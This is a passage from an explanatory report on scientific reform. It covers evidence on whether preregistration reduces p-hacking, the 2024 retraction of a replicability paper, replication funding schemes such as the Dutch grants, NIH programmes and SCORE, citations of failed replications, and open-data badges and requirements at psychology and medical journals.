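| Average time in review | 258 days | 269 days |
| Average citations | 18.3 | 15.1 |

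The researchers had predicted that preregistered studies would do better on the first five measures, but they found clear differences only in power analyses and sample sizes. The gaps in positive results, effect sizes and reporting errors could be due to chance. Preregistered studies were also cited somewhat more and appeared in journals with higher impact factors, which is some reassurance for scientists who fear that preregistering will make their papers harder to publish.

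Two groups of studies can report equal shares of positive results even if one p-hacked more, because larger samples also detect more real effects. Suppose each group tests 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, and each real effect is a correlation of 0.2. Studies with 116 participants would detect about 58% of the real effects, and studies with 216 would detect about 84%. If p-hacking raised the smaller studies' false positive rate to 0.31, they would produce 290 true positives and 155 false ones. The larger studies, without p-hacking and with a false positive rate of 0.05, would produce 420 and 25. Both groups would report 445 positive results, but 35% would be false in the first group and 6% in the second. Van den Akker and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for sample size and still found no difference in positive results. They call the check crude, but think that larger samples probably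 explain little.

The way they counted results may matter more. In the preregistered papers, they looked for the first result that matched each hypothesis in the plan. The other papers had no plans, so the researchers counted every result except those labelled exploratory or used to check the method. This included many minor results, which are less likely to be positive than a paper's main finding. That probably helps explain why only 68% of results in these papers were positive, whereas Scheel and colleagues found support for 96% of first hypotheses in the standard literature. It could also have hidden a real difference between preregistered and ordinary studies.

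Two earlier comparisons did find fewer positive results with preregistration. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found 64% in preregistered papers and 79% in others, and Toth and colleagues (2021) found 48% and 66%. Both counted registered reports as preregistered, which would have lowered the preregistered figures because registered reports have a low rate of positive results. Van den Akker and colleagues wanted to recalculate the results without registered reports, but neither team had disclosed which studies it coded.

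Schäfer and Schwarz also reported much smaller effects in preregistered papers, with a median of 0.16 compared with 0.36. Registered reports can't easily explain the gap, since effects in the ordinary preregistered papers were about as small as those in registered reports. But the comparison group was a random sample from across psychology. If preregistration is more common in subfields that study small effects, the gap would appear even if preregistering changed nothing.

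Selection is also a problem in all three comparisons. If careful researchers are more likely to preregister, preregistration should look better than it is, which makes the lack of a difference in positive results among the 193 pairs more surprising.

### What full plans add in economics

If researchers push results over the threshold for significance, there should be too many results just above it and too few just below. Brodeur and colleagues looked for this pattern in 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. For each result they used the z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The usual threshold for significance is a z-statistic of 1.96. Among results between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered trials were about two percentage points less likely to be significant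 than those from other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In several other tests, they also found little or no benefit from preregistration alone.

Preregistered trials showed less sign of bias toward significant results if the researchers had attached a pre-analysis plan. With a plan, results near the significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in preregistered trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in those without.

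The lower ratio for trials with a plan may not be due to the plan itself. Trials that were not preregistered had a ratio of 1.67, compared with 2.09 for trials registered without a plan. If registration alone had no effect, these two groups should have looked alike. The difference could be chance, or it could be a selection effect, in which careful economists attach plans and less careful ones register only what they must. If it is selection, requiring everyone to attach a plan would achieve less than the gap between 1.38 and 2.09 suggests.

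The definitions were also loose. A trial counted as preregistered if researchers registered it before it ended, by which time they might have seen some of the data. Only 29 of the 314 articles reported trials registered before they began. A plan counted as complete if researchers attached it before the trial ended, whatever it contained. Ofosu and Posner read 195 plans registered between 2011 and 2016 and concluded that such plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. Better plans might therefore have a larger effect than Brodeur and colleagues could measure.

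Preregistration may also have little to correct in randomised economics trials. Significant results from these trials were 1.65 times as likely to be published as other results, while an earlier study using the same method found a ratio of 4.72 for instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Economists rarely preregister instrumental-variable studies, which are also harder to preregister convincingly because the data often exist already and the researcher may have looked at them.

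Articles on preregistered trials did report results more fully, with about 59 test statistics on average, compared with 48 in the others. Listing outcomes publicly may make it harder for authors to leave out the disappointing ones.

### Whether researchers follow their plans

A registered plan can't restrain researchers if they depart from it without saying so and nobody checks. A study led by Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, found that only 15 of 92 published papers fully matched their plans. The papers reported preregistered studies that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG is a good test for preregistration because researchers have many defensible ways to filter and measure the signal. The team compared each paper with its plan on eight points, including the hypothesis, the sample size,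 the rules for excluding data and the statistical methods. The Transmitter reports that, on average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

Clayson does not think the researchers were dishonest. They were short of time and probably thought small changes weren't worth reporting. Some departures will have improved the studies, and nobody knows how many affected the results. Clayson's own study was a registered report, and the published paper lists where the team departed from its plan. Preregistered plans can change, but readers should be able to judge whether the changes helped the authors get the result they wanted.

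The search also found 385 registered EEG studies, only 92 of which had led to published papers. Some of the remaining 293 were probably still under way, and others may have failed or found nothing. Without a registry, nobody would know to ask about them. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who was not involved, suggests that researchers who don't publish a null result should at least add it to the registration.

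Journals could check papers against their plans, but their rules often don't require it. Since January 2018 the American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register their field experiments. Even so, only 35% of the trial results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. The association's registry accepts late entries, so authors can get a registration number without committing to anything in advance. Clayson suggests that journals assign a reviewer to compare each paper with its plan.

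### The retraction of a paper on high replicability

The best-known failure to check a plan involved some of preregistration's main supporters. In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four US laboratories had used pilot studies to pick a total of 16 promising effects. The laboratory that found each effect tested it again in a large preregistered study, and all four then tried to replicate it. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues said this justified confidence in large samples, preregistration and open methods. Brian Nosek, who ran one of the laboratories, directs the Center for Open Science, which announced the result in *The Reforms Are Working*.

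Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then read the registered plan. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they point out that the project originally set out to test the "decline effect", in which findings supposedly weaken as scientists keep studying them. According to the Center for Open Science's *The Decline Effect*, the idea came up at a 2012 meeting with researchers on extrasensory perception, some of whom suspected that observing a phenomenon could make it fade. The project found no such decline. The published paper moved most of that null result to a supplement and focused on the replication rate. It stated that all its analyses were preregistered, but the plan contained no analysis of replicability.

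This mattered because the replication rate depends on how researchers define it. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman lists three ways in which the paper's definition differed from earlier ones in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023). For example, the rate included each laboratory's replications of its own findings. These choices may have been reasonable, but without a plan readers couldn't know whether the team had made them before seeing the results. Hullman searched the project's files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to cover the main analysis.

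The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. The notice, which Smut Clyde (2024) quotes in full in *Decline and Fall*, cites the misstated aims, the missing preregistration, measures chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the false statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

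The episode shows that a false claim of preregistration can get through peer review at a leading journal, even in a paper about rigour by experts on the subject. But *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) points out that the registration also revealed that the study had begun with a different aim. Without a registered plan, the change would have been much harder to prove.

The retraction does not show that the 16 effects were false or that preregistration fails to make findings more reliable. But even with a perfect plan, the project could not have shown that preregistration works, because all four laboratories used every practice at once and no comparison group worked without them. Bak-Coleman and Devezer argue that this design could not support a causal claim, in a preprint quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023).

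The pilot studies could also have raised the success rate on their own. In Colquhoun's example, keeping only the hypotheses that pass one properly run test raises the share that are true from 10% to 64%. The paper said the pilots were preregistered too, but Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, found registrations for only a handful (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). People outside the project therefore cannot tell how many ideas the laboratories tried before settling on these 16.

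This screening also makes the 86% hard to compare with replication rates for published research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, reports a much larger project that tried to replicate findings from 164 papers that appeared between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers held up. Those findings had passed ordinary peer review but had not necessarily been confirmed in a second large study first.

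### Weak theories and recorded plans

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is evidence about a theory only if the theory clearly implies what the test should find. Many theories in psychology are too vague for that. Researchers can derive almost any prediction from the bare claim that mood affects judgement, and registering one doesn't make the theory more precise. If a theory does imply one exact prediction, anyone can check the prediction against the theory, so it matters much less when a researcher wrote it down.

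Registering a plan doesn't fix a badly designed test either. Suppose the researcher with the new teaching method registers every detail of the analysis and finds that pupils' scores rose, but only the most enthusiastic teachers had volunteered to use the method. The result is free of p-hacking and may well recur in another school with enthusiastic volunteers, but it doesn't show that the method works, because the teachers' enthusiasm could explain the higher scores.

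Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, accuse reformers of overgeneralising, a fault reformers criticise in others. They dispute the rule that researchers must never use the same data twice, for instance to form a hypothesis and then test it. They argue that such rules need mathematical proof, and that reusing data can be legitimate if the analysis accounts for it. For example, a researcher who looks for an effect in ten subgroups, and counts one only if p is below 0.005, has about a 5% chance of at least one false positive. That is the same risk as in a single test at the usual threshold, whether or not anyone registered the subgroups.

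But readers have to trust that the researcher tested only ten subgroups. A researcher who tested 40 and reported ten would have about an 18% risk of a false positive, and the paper would look the same. A registered plan gives readers a way to check the number. An analysis may be valid without one, but readers have few other ways to tell.

Other supporters say the critics have exaggerated their position. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Torture of Straw Men* responds that the claims Devezer and colleagues attack are similar but not identical to ones its author has made. Few supporters say preregistration can fix a theory. Even the announcement of the retracted paper's results acknowledged that a finding can replicate reliably and still be trivial or have a different cause from the one researchers propose.

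A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post suggests that preregistration could improve research indirectly. Vague theories and noisy measurements hurt a researcher's career less when the researcher can keep analysing the data until something is significant. If preregistration makes that harder, weak studies will more often produce null results, and researchers will have more reason to develop better theories and measurements before they start. This depends on detailed plans, on someone checking them, and on what journals do with the null results. If journals reject null results, researchers with weak theories could run many small preregistered studies and publish the few that happen to succeed.

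## Funding and publishing replications

Preregistration can make a new study more trustworthy, but it doesn't help verify findings already in journals. Someone has to repeat those studies, and most researchers have good reasons to leave that work to others.

One reason is the work involved. The cancer biology project set out to repeat 193 experiments. For 136 of them, the team had to ask the original authors for a cell line, antibody or other key material that no supplier or repository had. The authors offered to share materials for only 94 of these. Errington and colleagues report that the original authors gave no help or never replied for about a third of all the experiments.

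The other reason is credit. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, since anyone who repeats a study comes second by definition. In *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Moher, 2024), a survey of 1,630 scientists, 67% said their institution valued new research over replication, and 83% thought a replication would be harder to fund than a novel study. Even so, 57% said they had repeated someone else's study. Only 7% of the scientists invited gave usable answers, and they may care more about the subject than most. Published replications are rare, so much of this checking is probably never published.

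### The Dutch replication grants

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Bruine, Hillebrink and Man, 2026). Lakens (2016) recalls that the council responded to an earlier appeal for such grants by saying that replications could already compete for ordinary grants if they had "innovative elements", such as a new method.

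The council then set aside €3 million for three rounds between 2017 and 2019. It funded 24 projects, an average of about €125,000 each. Applicants had to pick an influential study and either reanalyse its data or collect new data with the same protocol. Two projects reanalysed data and 22 collected new data, most of them in the social sciences. The grants were competitive, so winning one counted as an achievement in itself, and the money did not depend on whether the original finding held up.

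The main evaluation, *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024), draws on 68 interviews and a workshop. Many of its authors held the grants, so it is more an account of their shared experience than an independent assessment, and it gives no overall success rate. The grant holders mainly complained that the council made them follow the original protocol too closely. One team rebuilt an old experiment with a slide projector, found that the projector distorted the results, and switched to a computer screen. Another repeated a brain-imaging study of self-control. It reproduced the original finding with the original analysis, which specialists now consider flawed, but not with an updated one. Under the strictest reading of the rules, the team would have stopped after the first analysis and reported a success.

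Derksen and colleagues also found that a replication usually costs more and takes longer than the original study. Samples have to be larger to meet modern standards, and the original researchers may have lost their materials or forgotten what they did. However, many grant holders learned more about their field's methods than they had expected, and some now use replications to train students.

A second Dutch programme has loosened the rules to let researchers vary the original design slightly. In December 2025 Open Science NL, part of the council, awarded 27 replication grants worth €5.2 million in total, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). The grants are too recent to have produced results.

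### Replication at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, began paying for replications directly in 2024, offering extra money to scientists who already held NIH grants and wanted a study repeated. NIH's *Funded Research* lists eight awards, on subjects ranging from gene editing in primates to a mouse model of a movement disorder. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), a set of slides, reports that one contractor had completed eight replications by May 2026 but does not give their results. Because grant holders volunteered for the scheme, scientists who doubted a finding could choose not to apply. Even if every replication succeeded, that would be weak evidence that NIH-funded research in general can be replicated.

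A 2025 programme on autism avoids some of this problem by paying two centres to validate the findings of 11 new projects. NIH also ran a Replication Prize, and in May 2026 it announced 20 winners of up to $5,000 each for proposing something worth replicating and 15 winners of up to $50,000 each for building replication into their normal work (NIH, 2026). The smaller prizes reward the idea for a replication, but someone else must find the money to carry it out.

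In April NIH (2026) announced a broader Replication and Reproducibility Initiative and a "highlighted topic", which encourages applications for research on rigour but has no dedicated funding. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) objects that NIH asked its own grantees whether it should audit them. That is a fair criticism of guidance and prizes, but less so of the eight completed replications, and NIH has proposed something much larger.

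NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026) went to an NIH advisory council for a vote in May 2026. It proposes spending $161.7 million over five years. Four replication centres would receive $74.4 million of this, and outside experts would choose which studies the centres repeat. The centres would agree in advance on what counts as success. Another $40.3 million would pay for experiments on incentives, including changes to the criteria universities use for promotion and tenure.

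### Journals and team events

Funding a replication is of limited use if no journal will publish it. In 1979 psychologists founded the journal *Replications in Social Psychology*, which closed after three issues. Romero (2019) argues in *Philosophy of science and the replicability crisis* that separate journals make replications look unimportant and that prestigious journals should accept them instead.

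Since 2018, *Royal Society Open Science* has guaranteed to publish replications of studies it first published. The replicator gets a paper in the same journal as the original researcher, and the journal takes some responsibility for what it has printed. There appears to be no published evaluation of how many replications the guarantee has attracted. The guarantee includes no funding, so it mainly helps people who already have the means to do the work.

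The journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science* introduced Registered Replication Reports in 2013. In these registered reports, laboratories in several countries follow a single protocol, often drawn up with the original author's advice, and pool their data. Psychologists had completed about ten by 2020. One of the best known, from 2016, tested "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Twenty-three laboratories tested more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. A single laboratory could hardly have settled the question as convincingly, but each researcher earned only one place in a long list of authors.

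The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, also offers shared authorship. At its Replication Games, small teams spend a day with the data and code from a recent paper, looking for errors and trying other reasonable analyses. Participants can become co-authors of a paper that combines the results. The first such paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), covered 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% were computationally reproducible, meaning that teams could get the reported numbers from the original data and code. About a quarter of the articles contained coding errors, and roughly 70% of the reanalyses supported the original result.

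The institute has since run a larger check with a single journal, *Psychological Science*. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that 67 teams examined 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Starting from the authors' final dataset, 58% of the teams could reproduce everything and 9% could reproduce nothing. Starting from the raw data, 28% could reproduce everything and 37% nothing. Most of the problems therefore arose in cleaning the data and deciding whom to exclude, steps that also give researchers many opportunities for p-hacking.

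These checks are cheap because they need no new participants, but they can't detect a false positive that arose by chance. If the students who heard the Beatles happened to be younger than the others, an error-free reanalysis of the data would produce the same result.

### SCORE: 164 papers from the social and behavioural sciences

The largest recent programme to collect new evidence is SCORE, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding in 2019. DARPA wanted to know whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate, and it needed real replications to test the predictions. SCORE involved 865 researchers, who drew claims from 3,900 papers. Its replication rate was 49%, compared with 86% in Protzko and colleagues' retracted paper.

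The team judged 1,500 of these papers eligible for replication, started on 198 and finished 164. It chose the papers at random, but which replications went ahead depended on feasibility, so expensive studies are probably underrepresented. Reviewers approved each design in advance. Some teams recruited new participants, while others used existing datasets that the original researchers had not analysed.

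*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 49% of papers replicated successfully, meaning that the replication gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. Replications of another 40% gave a null result, and 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. Success rates ranged from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but with only 13 education papers, the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Replications with new participants succeeded about as often as those with existing data.

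The 49% figure depends on the definition of success. The team tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest rate comes from asking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the two studies, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

The success rate was 49%, but some of the failures probably involved real effects that the original papers exaggerated, as would be expected from publication bias and p-hacking. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A replication with 545 participants, the median number, would almost never fail to detect a true correlation of 0.25, but would fail to detect one of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

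SCORE also checked papers without collecting new data. The organisers report in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) that at least five analysts reexamined each of 100 papers in their own way, and that 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion. A paper's result on one kind of check was only weakly related to its results on the others, so reanalysis can't replace replication. Human forecasters, however, predicted the replication results correctly in 76% to 78% of cases, while none of the three automated systems was consistently effective.

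The papers in SCORE date from 2018 or earlier, so it mostly describes research from before the reforms took hold. A similar project on newer papers could show whether anything has improved.

### What the schemes produced and what replicators earned

| Scheme | Size | Replications or checks | What replicators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch grants, 2017–2019 | €3 million | 24 projects funded | A competitive grant |
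| Dutch grants, 2025 | €5.2 million | 27 projects funded | A competitive grant |
| NIH replication awards | 8 awards | 8 completed | Extra money for existing grant holders, and contract work |
| NIH Replication Prize | 35 prizes | None required for the 20 smaller prizes | Up to $5,000 or $50,000 |
| Registered Replication Reports | Often 20 or more laboratories each | About 10 by 2020 | Shared authorship |
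| Institute for Replication | Two large projects | 174 articles, mostly checked with the original data | Shared authorship |
| SCORE | 865 researchers | 164 papers | Shared authorship, including a *Nature* paper with 292 authors |
| R3PEATS (proposed) | $161.7 million | None yet | Grants, and awards tied to promotion rules |

The Dutch grants, the NIH awards, the Registered Replication Reports and SCORE all produced replications that probably would not otherwise exist, but none has been shown to affect replicators' careers. A grant or a *Nature* paper helps a CV, but nobody has compared the later jobs or promotions of replicators with those of similar researchers who did new work. Most of the Dutch grant holders said that colleagues appreciated their replications, but in 2024 they were still asking universities to count replication in hiring and evaluation, and warning funders that replicating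 may lead to fewer papers and citations.

R3PEATS is the only scheme here aimed directly at employers. It would test new promotion criteria, give "Rigor Scholar Awards" to new faculty, and hold their universities accountable for rewarding careful work. Researchers have rarely tested reforms by universities, so even a disappointing result would be informative.

### Citations after a failed replication

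Replications could still earn credit, and correct the record, if other scientists read and cited them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap remained after the failures were public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged that they had not replicated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, which would explain why the less reliable papers attract more attention.

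In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel compared citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 before and after their replications appeared together in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Schafmeister (2021) reached much the same conclusion using the same set of replications, so the two studies are not independent.

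Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) also found only a small fall in favourable citations of four prominent findings, even after large, dedicated replications had strongly contradicted them. Most articles citing these findings didn't mention the replication. The 2015 project's replications may have been especially easy to overlook, because they were all reported in a single paper that became famous for its overall success rate. A psychologist citing one of the original studies might not have known that it was included.

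A newer test is somewhat more encouraging. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14%. At that rate, a paper that would have received 100 further citations would receive 86. The decline grew over time. With more papers, the researchers could detect a modest effect that von Hippel might have missed. Some of the decline may have occurred because replicators chose findings that psychologists had already begun to doubt.

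Replicators can therefore expect little credit from citations. Derksen and colleagues mention that the brain-imaging replication had no citations more than a year after publication, while the original had gained over a hundred in about the same period. They want journals to link each original paper to its replications and invite the original researchers to reply. NIH is trying something similar for all of biomedicine. Newsroom America reported in September 2026 that PubMed, NIH's database of medical papers, had launched an experimental tool covering 29 million publications that shows where replication studies fit. Such links should help if researchers often fail to cite replications because they don't know about them, but will help less if researchers know about them and prefer the original result.

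### Romero's proposal for professional replicators

The philosopher Felipe Romero thinks that grants and journal sections don't fix the underlying problem that replication is nobody's job. In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* (2018), he says a good system would reward replicators whatever they find, choose studies systematically and operate long term.

The usual ways of getting replications done all have shortcomings. Original researchers would prefer their findings to replicate. Researchers who want to build on earlier work will check only the findings they need. Students cost little and benefit from the training, but they have small budgets and soon move on. Large collaborations produce convincing results but rely on volunteers, who tend to choose famous effects. The Dutch grants paid regardless of the result, but applicants chose which studies to replicate, and six years passed between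 the last of the original rounds and the new awards.

Romero's *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) proposes splitting the scientific community into two groups. One would look for new discoveries, and the other would replicate studies, reanalyse data, combine evidence and criticise theories. Romero argues that the second group needs its own reward system. Formal models address the separate question of how large its rewards should be. Universities could create posts that include replication among their duties and promote people for the quality of their checks, so that confirming findings would help a replicator's career as much as overturning them.

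The scheme might give replicators a secure job without giving them respect. If scientists regard replication as second-class work, a separate profession could reinforce that view, much as a separate journal did. Ambitious graduates would avoid it, and discoverers could more easily dismiss its results. Discoverers would also miss the lessons that the Dutch grant holders learned from repeating someone else's study. Derksen and colleagues prefer to make replication a normal part of research, for example by encouraging PhD students to include one in their thesis. This avoids creating a lower-status group, but young researchers would still compete with others who spent the same time on something new.

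Relations between the two groups could also turn hostile, as they did after some early failed replications in psychology, when original researchers questioned the replicators' competence and accused them of bullying. A failed replication can damage someone's chances of a job or promotion, and replicators make mistakes too, so Romero acknowledges that someone has to check their work. Paying replicators equally for every result would still leave some temptation to find failures, because overturning a well-known finding brings fame. Registered reports would reduce quarrels over method but could not resolve every dispute. Some social psychologists hold that behaviour depends so heavily on its setting that a failed direct replication is uninformative without a theory to explain the difference.

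At the first Dutch programme's €125,000 per project, repeating 1,000 studies would cost €125 million, some of which would otherwise pay for new research. AI agents may make it much cheaper to reanalyse existing data, but not to recruit patients or breed mice. A replication service would therefore have to be selective, and forecasts like SCORE's could help it choose. Repeating a study is most worthwhile when doctors or policymakers rely on the finding and well-informed people disagree about whether it will hold up.

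## Badges and requirements for open data

Reanalysing a published study is much cheaper than repeating it, but it requires the original data. Many journals only recommend that authors send data to anyone who asks. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, cite an attempt to obtain the data behind 111 highly cited articles in psychology and psychiatry, in which the data for 76 articles never became available.

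Authors have reasons not to share their data. Cleaning and labelling a dataset takes time, rarely counts toward promotion, and may mainly lead to someone else finding a mistake in it. Journals can reward authors who share their data, or refuse to publish those who don't.

### How a badge works

An open-data badge is a small symbol at the top of an article. The journal *Biostatistics* introduced badges for data and code in 2009, and the Center for Open Science later designed the version that psychology journals adopted. To earn one, authors must post all relevant, digitally shareable data in an open repository and link to it in the article.

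At *Psychological Science*, authors applied for a badge after the journal accepted their article. They signed a form stating that they met the criteria, and the journal might then confirm that the data existed. Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker call this the disclosure method in *What's in a badge?* (2023). In the peer-review method, a reviewer or editor examines the files before the journal awards a badge. This check can range from a quick look to rerunning the whole analysis.

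The theory behind badges comes from research on signalling. Readers can't easily tell which authors would welcome scrutiny. A badge makes this visible at a glance, so authors can build a reputation by sharing data. Badges cost journals very little, and authors who don't care about them can ignore them. However, a badge is informative only if readers can trust it and some papers lack one. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* mentions the criticism that badges can become a goal in themselves, in which case authors would do the minimum needed to get one.

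If a journal requires open data, authors who won't share theirs have to publish elsewhere, unless the journal exempts them, for example to protect medical records. The requirement doesn't depend on reputation, and sharing earns no special credit because it is the journal's rule. The journal risks more than it does with badges, since it may lose good papers, and it has to check that authors comply.

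### *Psychological Science* before and after badges

*Psychological Science* began offering badges in January 2014. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, examined all 2,478 empirical articles published in this journal and four other psychology journals between 2012 and May 2015. Before badges, 2.5% of the articles in *Psychological Science* reported open data. Afterwards, an average of 22.8% did, with the rate reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, which had no badges, the rate fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

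Some authors wrongly say that their data are available, so the researchers also followed the links. The table covers articles whose authors said the data were on a website or in a repository.

| Articles | Number | Data were there | Data looked complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals without badges | 37 | 41% | 16% |
| *Psychological Science*, before badges | 10 | 90% | 20% |
| *Psychological Science*, after badges began, article without one | 18 | 78% | 39% |
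| *Psychological Science*, article with a badge | 46 | 100% | 83% |

Articles with badges have an advantage partly because the badge criteria exclude data on a personal website. But authors had to meet those criteria to get the badge, and a clear list of what to deposit may have helped them as much as the symbol did.

Sharing did not increase in the four comparison journals, so a trend across the whole field probably doesn't explain the rise at *Psychological Science*. The comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at that journal, however. According to *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*, the critic Hilda Bastian pointed out that *Psychological Science* made four other changes in 2014, so badges may not explain the whole rise.

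The badges could also have attracted authors who would have shared their data anyway. Kidwell and colleagues find this implausible, since so few psychologists had shared data before and the journal received many of the 2014 articles before it announced the policy. Several of them worked at the Center for Open Science, so they are not neutral, but the increase is too large and sudden to dismiss. The effect was much smaller at *Biostatistics*, where data sharing rose by 7.6 percentage points after the journal introduced badges and code sharing did not change.

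### The randomised trial at *BMJ Open*

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of badges. *BMJ Open* is a medical journal that already required authors to state in every article whether their data were available. The researchers recruited authors who had submitted papers and randomly assigned 160 papers to two groups of 80. Authors in both groups received an email about data sharing, but only one group's email offered a badge. The outcome was whether the authors had put data in a public repository and the researchers could download and open the files.

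After the researchers excluded rejected papers and some others, 57 papers remained in the badge group and 54 in the control group. In each group, authors had shared their data for two papers, and 56% of authors said their data were available on request.

The trial found no evidence that badges increase data sharing, but it was too small to show that they have no effect. The researchers had wanted 171 papers per group. The estimated odds ratio, which is the odds of sharing in the badge group divided by the odds in the control group, was 0.9 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 9.0). At the upper end of that interval, badges would raise the sharing rate from about 4% to about 26%, which is as large as the average increase at *Psychological Science*. An increase to nearly 40% is unlikely given the trial's results.

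The two studies also tested different things. *Psychological Science* asked authors who had perhaps never thought about sharing their data to consider it, and they saw badges on other people's articles and in the journal's emails. The *BMJ Open* trial compared authors who had all received a message about sharing, so it measured only the added effect of offering a badge. Brian Nosek, a co-author of the earlier study, told the trial's researchers that badges need a stronger signal from the journal than a single email. If badges work by changing what authors think their colleagues expect, a trial would have to randomise whole journals to test that effect, which would be difficult and expensive.

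Medical data are also harder to share, because patients may not have agreed to it and an anonymous record can sometimes identify them. Psychologists had been arguing about replication for years, so they may have been more willing to change. Hardly any authors in the trial shared their data, even though an ethics committee had insisted that they opt in, so they should have been unusually sympathetic to open data. Larger rewards might do more. The Berlin Institute of Health, for example, offered a total of €200,000 to researchers who disclosed the data behind their publications.

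### Compulsory sharing at *Cognition*

The psychology journal *Cognition* made open data a condition of publication for articles submitted from 1 March 2015. Hardwicke and colleagues compared 417 articles submitted before that date with 174 submitted after it. The share with a statement that data were available rose from 25% to 78%. They also checked whether the data files opened, were complete and had understandable labels. By that standard, 6% of all articles had reusable data before the rule and 49% did afterwards.

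Sharing had already been increasing at *Cognition*, so the researchers estimated the existing trend and looked for a break in it when the rule took effect, a method called an interrupted time series. An article submitted just after that date was about 1.5 times as likely to have a data statement as one submitted just before, and the trend then became steeper. The method accounts for steady change but not for another event at the same time, and *Cognition* got a new editor-in-chief when the rule took effect. Authors who disliked the rule could also have submitted their work elsewhere, although the journal's regular authors kept publishing there and its output grew.

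*Cognition*'s data-sharing requirement seems to have achieved more than *Psychological Science*'s badges did. In the first 17 months of badges, no more than about 17% of *Psychological Science* articles came with complete data, although some authors had submitted too early to apply for a badge and the rate was rising quickly. But more than a fifth of the *Cognition* articles subject to the requirement had no data statement, and the editors knew of no authors who had asked for an exemption. Compliance improved, and by the end of the study nearly every article had a statement and about three-quarters of the datasets looked reusable.

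### Getting the published numbers from the shared data

Researchers may be unable to reproduce a paper's numbers even from a dataset that looks complete. Hardwicke and colleagues took 35 of the *Cognition* articles with reusable data and tried to recalculate one set of fairly simple results from each. They succeeded for 11 articles on their own and for another 11 with the authors' help. In the remaining 13, at least one number was off by 10% or more, or the article didn't explain the analysis well enough for them to repeat it. About half of the problems came from incomplete or ambiguous descriptions of the analysis.

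Most of these errors were minor. Of the 1,324 numbers the team checked, 64 were off by 10% or more, and no p-value moved across the 0.05 threshold. In ten of the 13 articles the errors probably didn't affect the conclusion, and in the other three the team couldn't tell.

Shared code should remove much of the guesswork from reproducing a paper's results. Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, looked at 62 registered reports, whose authors they expected to be unusually committed to openness. Thirty-six came with both data and code, and the team reproduced the main results of 21 of those. Most failures happened because part of the code was missing or the code stopped with an error. Checking an article took 24 minutes on average, compared with an estimated 2 to 25 hours at *Cognition*, where the checkers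 wrote their own code and a report on each article.

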